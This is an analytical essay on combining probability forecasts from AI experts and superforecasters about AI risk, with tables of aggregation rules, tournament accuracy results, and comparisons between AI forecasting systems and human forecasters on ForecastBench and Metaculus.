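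The starting point matters a lot for rare events. Suppose two people start at 1% and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds, so both say about 2%. Their combined forecast should be 3.9%. If an organiser multiplies their odds instead, the result is 0.04%, because this counts the low starting point twice. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns against this double-counting. Extremizing away from 50% would therefore push the forecast below 2% when it should rise.

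Extremizing has improved scores in several forecasting tournaments, but *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls the usual techniques ad hoc because they adjust an average without explaining how people arrived at their forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the averages of superforecaster teams often need little or no extremizing, because the members have already shared what they know. The same should apply to experts and forecasters who have debated for weeks. The case for extremizing is strongest when panel members know different things and have never talked.

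### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

The averaging rule hardly matters when two forecasts are close, but it matters a lot when they are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, the final medians of the two camps in 2023.

| Rule | When it makes sense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | One group's view of the world is right, and each is equally likely to be the one | 10% |
| Mean in log odds | Both groups estimate the same log odds, with similar random errors | 1.7% |
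| Multiply the odds | Independent evidence, common starting point of 50% | 0.03% |
| Multiply the odds, counting the start once | Independent evidence, common starting point of 1% | 2.9% |
| Multiply the odds, counting the start once | Independent evidence, common starting point of 0.1% | 23% |

The last result is higher than either forecast because both camps' figures are above the starting point of 0.1%. Neither assumption behind multiplying the odds fits the 2023 study, since the camps had heard the same arguments and probably started from very different probabilities.

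That leaves the two means, which differ by a factor of six. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the concerned group's forecast, while the log-odds mean is also sensitive to how small the skeptics' forecast is. If the skeptics had said 0.0001% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the log-odds mean would fall to 0.05%. If the concerned group had said 40%, the arithmetic mean would double to 20%, while the log-odds mean would rise only to 2.8%. The log-odds mean depends heavily on whether a skeptic means one in a thousand or one in a million, a distinction that many people can't make reliably.

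*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who asks two experts, hears 1% and 10%, and doesn't know whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be the one worth believing, their probability should be the average of the two, 5.5%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 3.2%.

This reasoning suits the AI dispute better because the camps seem to disagree about which picture of the world applies, rather than making noisy measurements of the same thing. It also lets readers choose their own weights, although that choice is difficult and no formula can make it for them. Someone who gives the concerned group's view a 10% chance of being right should arrive at 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2.1%.

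In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI were 0.38% and 3%. The arithmetic mean of these is 1.7%, and averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. Few decisions would depend on that difference.

### The median of a mixed panel

Wang and colleagues find little agreement in the literature on whether the median or the mean is more accurate. But in a mixed panel, the smaller group can have almost no effect on the median.

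Suppose that all 88 superforecasters in 2022 had given lower answers than all 29 AI experts. The median of the 117 answers would have been the 59th from the bottom, which was a superforecaster's, and it would have been the same whether the experts all said 5% or all said 90%. Trimming the highest and lowest tenth before taking a mean would not help much, since the highest tenth would all be experts' answers.

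Having equal numbers in each group doesn't solve the problem. In the 2023 study, every skeptic finished at 2% or below and every concerned participant at 2.4% or above. The median of all 22 forecasts is therefore 2.2%, halfway between the highest skeptic and the lowest concerned participant. It depends only on those two forecasts, which are the least typical of their groups. The mean of all 22 is about 12%.

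It is better to calculate each group's median and then combine the two with an openly chosen weight. If all the forecasts are pooled instead, each group's influence depends on how many of its members accepted the invitation.

### Whether to report one number

A single combined forecast is useful for questions that resolve soon, and researchers can compare its accuracy with each group's. For 2100, a combined forecast of 10% describes almost nobody's opinion in the 2023 study. The figure would be the same if everyone had agreed on 10%, but a government should respond differently to the two situations. More debate is unlikely to change an estimate that everyone shares, whereas if half say 20% and half say 0.12%, finding out which half is right could be very valuable.

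Still, someone setting a budget has to act on some estimate. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. The arithmetic mean, log-odds mean and median of all 22 forecasts are all above 1%, so the decision doesn't depend on which of them is right. If the measure is worthwhile only above 5%, only the arithmetic mean is high enough to justify it. Organisers should publish both groups' medians, the spread within each group, and the rule and weights behind any combined figure, so that readers can check whether their own decision depends on how the forecasts were combined.

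## Whether combined panels have beaten either group

To find out whether a real panel gained from mixing experts with forecasters, researchers need to score the experts' forecast, the forecasters' forecast, and the combined forecast on the same questions. Most studies report at most two of these scores.

Testing whether a combined panel beats either group requires the panel's own score as well as the experts' and the forecasters' scores. Suppose the experts' Brier score is 0.20 and the forecasters' is 0.18, where lower is better. If the combined panel scores 0.17, a reader should use it, even though the experts did worse than the forecasters. If it scores 0.19, the reader should use the forecasters alone.

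A combined forecast that beats the typical panel member is also weak evidence for mixing the two groups, because the combined forecast of a crowd made up entirely of superforecasters would usually beat its typical member too.

### The 38 resolved questions

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament on 38 questions about AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

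So neither group, experts or superforecasters, outperformed the other. FRI also took the median of all participants' forecasts and found that it was about one standard deviation more accurate than the average participant. If scores followed a bell curve, the median would have been more accurate than roughly five in six participants.

This is the most relevant result so far for hybrid panels on AI, but FRI's summary doesn't include separate scores for the superforecasters' and experts' medians. The gain over individuals could have come almost entirely from combining many people's forecasts. Each group started with at least about 80 members, so its median would already have removed much of the individual error.

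The pooled median was also compared with two simple algorithms, which were harder to beat. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. There was weak evidence that the pooled median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. FRI points out that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A trend line would presumably do worse on questions about sudden changes, but organisers could easily add one to a panel.

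Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' forecasts of long-term risks, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The accuracy scores therefore didn't help readers decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, and weighting the risk forecasts by them would have little justification.

### When both groups miss on the same side

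Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't always beat the better group, as the AI questions show. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the experts gave a probability of 21.4% to the result that AI achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%. The equal-weight average is about 15.4%. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is (1 − 0.214)² = 0.618, the superforecasters' is 0.823, and the average's is 0.717. Lower scores are better, so the average is more accurate than the superforecasters but less accurate than the experts.

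The same thing happened on the other three AI benchmarks for which FRI published probabilities. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the third question was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives each probability, with its Brier score in brackets.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Average of the two |
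|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% (0.618) | 9.3% (0.823) | 15.4% (0.717) |
| MMLU | 25% (0.563) | 7.2% (0.861) | 16.1% (0.704) |
| QuALITY | 43.5% (0.319) | 20.1% (0.638) | 31.8% (0.465) |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% (0.835) | 2.3% (0.955) | 5.5% (0.894) |
| Mean score | 0.584 | 0.819 | 0.695 |

Extremizing the combined forecast would have made it worse. The forecast on MATH was already too low, and doubling the average log odds lowers it further, to 2.7%. That gives a score of 0.946, which is worse than either group's.

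Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On both questions, an average of the two groups' forecasts would have been more accurate than the experts' but less accurate than the superforecasters'.

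A reader who trusted the experts on AI and the superforecasters on climate would have beaten the average on all six questions. But few people could have known to do that in 2022, and someone who chose the wrong group would have done worse than the average every time.

The average of the two groups' forecasts can beat both groups overall without being closest on any single question, if each group is closer on some questions. But the gain may be tiny. On the four AI benchmarks, the average had a mean score of 0.695, barely better than 0.701, the midpoint between the groups' scores.

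The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so if he does, both groups' forecasts will again have been far too low.

### Panels outside AI

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could score human panels within weeks. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022) describes six surveys by McAndrew and colleagues, in which 404 people made 2,021 forecasts on 33 questions. The forecasting site Metaculus supplied 71 of the participants and Good Judgment Open supplied 333. The researchers combined the answers and measured the percentage difference between the middle of the combined forecast and the true figure.

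The panel forecast deaths very accurately, with an average error of 7% and errors below 0.5% in two of the surveys. It did badly on new cases and hospital admissions in the first survey, missing by 58% and 60%. Over all the questions, the combined forecast was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual ones. That is a modest result, because the median of a set of guesses is always at least as close to the truth as about half of them. If the truth is above the median, for example, every guess below the median is further away.

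McAndrew and colleagues also compared the panel with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined predictions from computational models.

| | Human panel's mean error | Forecast Hub's mean error | Surveys in which the panel was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 33.5% | 32.8% | 3 of 6 |
| Deaths | 7% | 10% | 4 of 6 |

Six comparisons of each kind are too few to distinguish the two kinds. The scores are also for the whole panel, so they can't show whether the panel beat its own specialists or generalists.

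An earlier project surveyed experts in modelling infectious diseases from February to May 2020 and averaged their predictions with equal weights. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that this average accurately predicted confirmed cases a week ahead. It also reviews a separate study in which experts were more accurate and better calibrated than non-experts, but still underestimated the pandemic. Adding the non-experts would have helped only if they had tended to overestimate it. *Chimeric forecasting* instead proposes combining human forecasts with computational models. This may be more promising, since people can take account of newly announced policies and models can calculate how infections spread.

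*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, describes the widespread belief that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% as a misconception. The claim comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which tested the Good Judgment Project's best-performing method of combining forecasts. The lead may owe something to that method as well as to the forecasters. The study compared one group with the other, so it is no evidence that a mixed panel would beat both.

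The review found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists. In the best one, health professionals and forecasters did about equally well. In others, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. If 500 forecasters beat five experts, for example, it may be more because of their number than their skill.

Metaculus has run one mixed panel on AI. In late 2019 and early 2020, it invited top forecasters and AI safety experts to answer questions about AI progress, and 34 of these had resolved when *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviewed them. On the 11 questions with numerical answers, the panel's average log score (higher is better) was 1.766, compared with 0.701 in a later tournament on AI progress. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, it averaged 0.246.

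The scores of 1.766 and 0.701 are hard to compare because the two tournaments asked different questions, and the earlier ones may have been easier. Open Philanthropy reports that the later crowd's forecasts showed no overall tendency to expect progress too soon or too late, so that crowd was not obviously naive about AI. The panel's scores also combine both kinds of participants.

The choice of members can change a panel's answer, even apart from whether they are experts or generalists. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. A panel with more people who expect it before 2030 will have a higher median forecast, which may be more accurate in some years but not in others.

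### Whether discussion added accuracy

Organisers can skip months of debate if averaging the experts' and forecasters' answers works just as well. To test this fairly, they would first collect private forecasts from both groups. They would then randomly assign half the participants to discuss the questions in mixed teams and ask the rest to reconsider alone. If the first half's combined forecast improved more, the extra improvement would be due to discussion.

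The Forecasting Research Institute put everyone through the same programme in 2022 and 2023, so it did not randomly assign participants to different conditions. The Good Judgment Project did assign people to teams at random, but its volunteers answered geopolitical questions and did not work with AI specialists.

Without random assignment, the next best test would compare the tournament's first private forecasts with its final ones on the 38 resolved questions. News in between would still affect the comparison, and Karger has said that too few people answered the shorter-run questions both early and late.

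*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the standard deviation of participants' median estimates and how much this spread changed as participants discussed during the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters' spread | Experts' spread |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Down 38% | Up 35% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Down 42% | Up 207% |

The superforecasters' answers converged, but the experts' spread widened, roughly tripling on the Bostrom question. Arguing did not necessarily deepen the experts' disagreement, since a few extreme answers can have that effect in a small group, and many experts dropped out.

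Neither change shows whether the forecasts became more accurate. The superforecasters may have shared good evidence, or they may have settled on a common mistake. Either would reduce the spread, and we can't tell which happened until the questions resolve. Organisers could publish the combined private forecast beside the final one and score both.

### AI systems reach the superforecasters' level

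Since the 2022 tournament, language models have become good enough to be plausible panel members. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of automatically generated questions about future events. At that time, the models did worse than the superforecasters' median forecast, even when they could see forecasts from a human crowd.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the benchmark. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from the company Cassi AI. The system searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones, and combines forecasts from several models.

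FRI bases its claim of parity on not finding a significant difference. For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a deficit at least as large 41% of the time. For the leading submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These lower values are weaker evidence of parity, because a modest real deficit could easily produce them.

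ForecastBench's dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, where a machine can look up far more history than a person. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and more often need judgement about one-off events. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on early results for dataset questions. On market questions, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no system with a named developer had done before.

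FRI acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' forecasts on later questions, and this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising. Good Judgment also makes the same complaint about the market questions as about the data-heavy ones. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

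The company has a commercial interest, but its point about teamwork is a strong one for anyone designing a panel. FRI compared AI with the combined answers of people who had worked alone. A team of superforecasters that had debated the questions might have done better. A new round in which people again work alone would update the human scores but wouldn't show how a good team compares with AI.

Another objection is that some models copy market prices. Systems could see the current price on market questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. A model can therefore get a respectable score while adding almost nothing to the market price, but GPT-4.5 is an old model, so this doesn't show that Cassi's system copies.

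*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the market price. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. By this standard, a reader could have matched the best humans or the best machines by looking up the price.

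A market price is already a kind of combined forecast. If a superforecaster and an AI system both start from it, averaging their answers counts it twice. *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting shows that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters had beaten the market, partly by staying more confident of a cut in September 2025 than market prices implied.

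### Live contests between people and bots

Metaculus has its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question. The table shows the bot team's score in each season, with zero meaning a tie. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the p-values for the first four seasons.

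| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Not significant |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

These results are better evidence than many earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats papers that test models on past events as unreliable, because information about the outcome can leak into the model's answer. The Metaculus questions avoid this problem because their outcomes were not yet known when the forecasts were made. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals in mid-2027, and the summer result suggests that this was not too optimistic.

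Still, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot that summer, though people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. But AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the more open Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, with humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

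The summer results also show that enlarging a panel can make it less accurate. The top ten bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, nearly 12 points a question worse than the top ten. The other 264 bots were weaker, and presumably many of them made the same mistakes, so their errors did not cancel out.

### Mixed panels of people and machines

When two teams are nearly tied, the average of their forecasts should score better than either team, even if they disagree only a little. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose that two events happen, and the professionals gave them 80% and 60% while the bots gave them 60% and 80%. The teams tie, but their average is 70% for both events, which scores about one point a question better than either team. That gain is four times the professionals'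 lead in the summer of 2026. This hypothetical example assumes that each team does better on some questions.

Several studies have combined human and machine forecasts, though they compare the result with people more often than with machines. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE, a system built for a US government competition. SAGE combined human forecasts with statistical ones and beat its human-only baseline. In another system, forecasters chose which past cases to use as a comparison, looked up how often the event had occurred in them, and outperformed statistical models. Both systems predate today's language models.

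Schoenegger and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One group's assistant followed the practices of good forecasters. A second group's assistant had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

Both forecasting assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, partly because of one question with extreme answers. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. People may have gained mostly from having a stronger model to argue with or look things up with, whatever advice it gave.

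The researchers found no consistent evidence for their worry that people who consult the same model would give similar answers and so make their combined forecast worse. But the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and every group had some kind of AI help. The comparison with the control group doesn't show whether a person with an assistant beats the assistant alone. Comparing those two becomes more important as AI systems approach the best human forecasters, because human input can then lower the AI's score.

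A human member may also be less independent than the organisers suppose. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If a superforecaster consults a model and the panel then averages their forecast with that same model's forecast, the model gets more weight than the organisers intended. Organisers could collect each person's forecast before that person sees any AI output, but this would be hard to enforce over several weeks.

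People may still contribute by checking AI systems' work. These systems sometimes fail to read web pages, misapply probability, become too confident in their own reasoning or miss a connection that another forecaster would notice. People make most of these mistakes too, but not necessarily on the same questions. But an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. Having the AI do the research and experts look for what it missed seems better than averaging three numbers.

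AI systems may be less useful for finding cruxes. The 2023 method relied on conditional forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025. The systems seemed to misinterpret the conditional questions. Specialists at FRI expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and were preparing an experiment to measure the difference.
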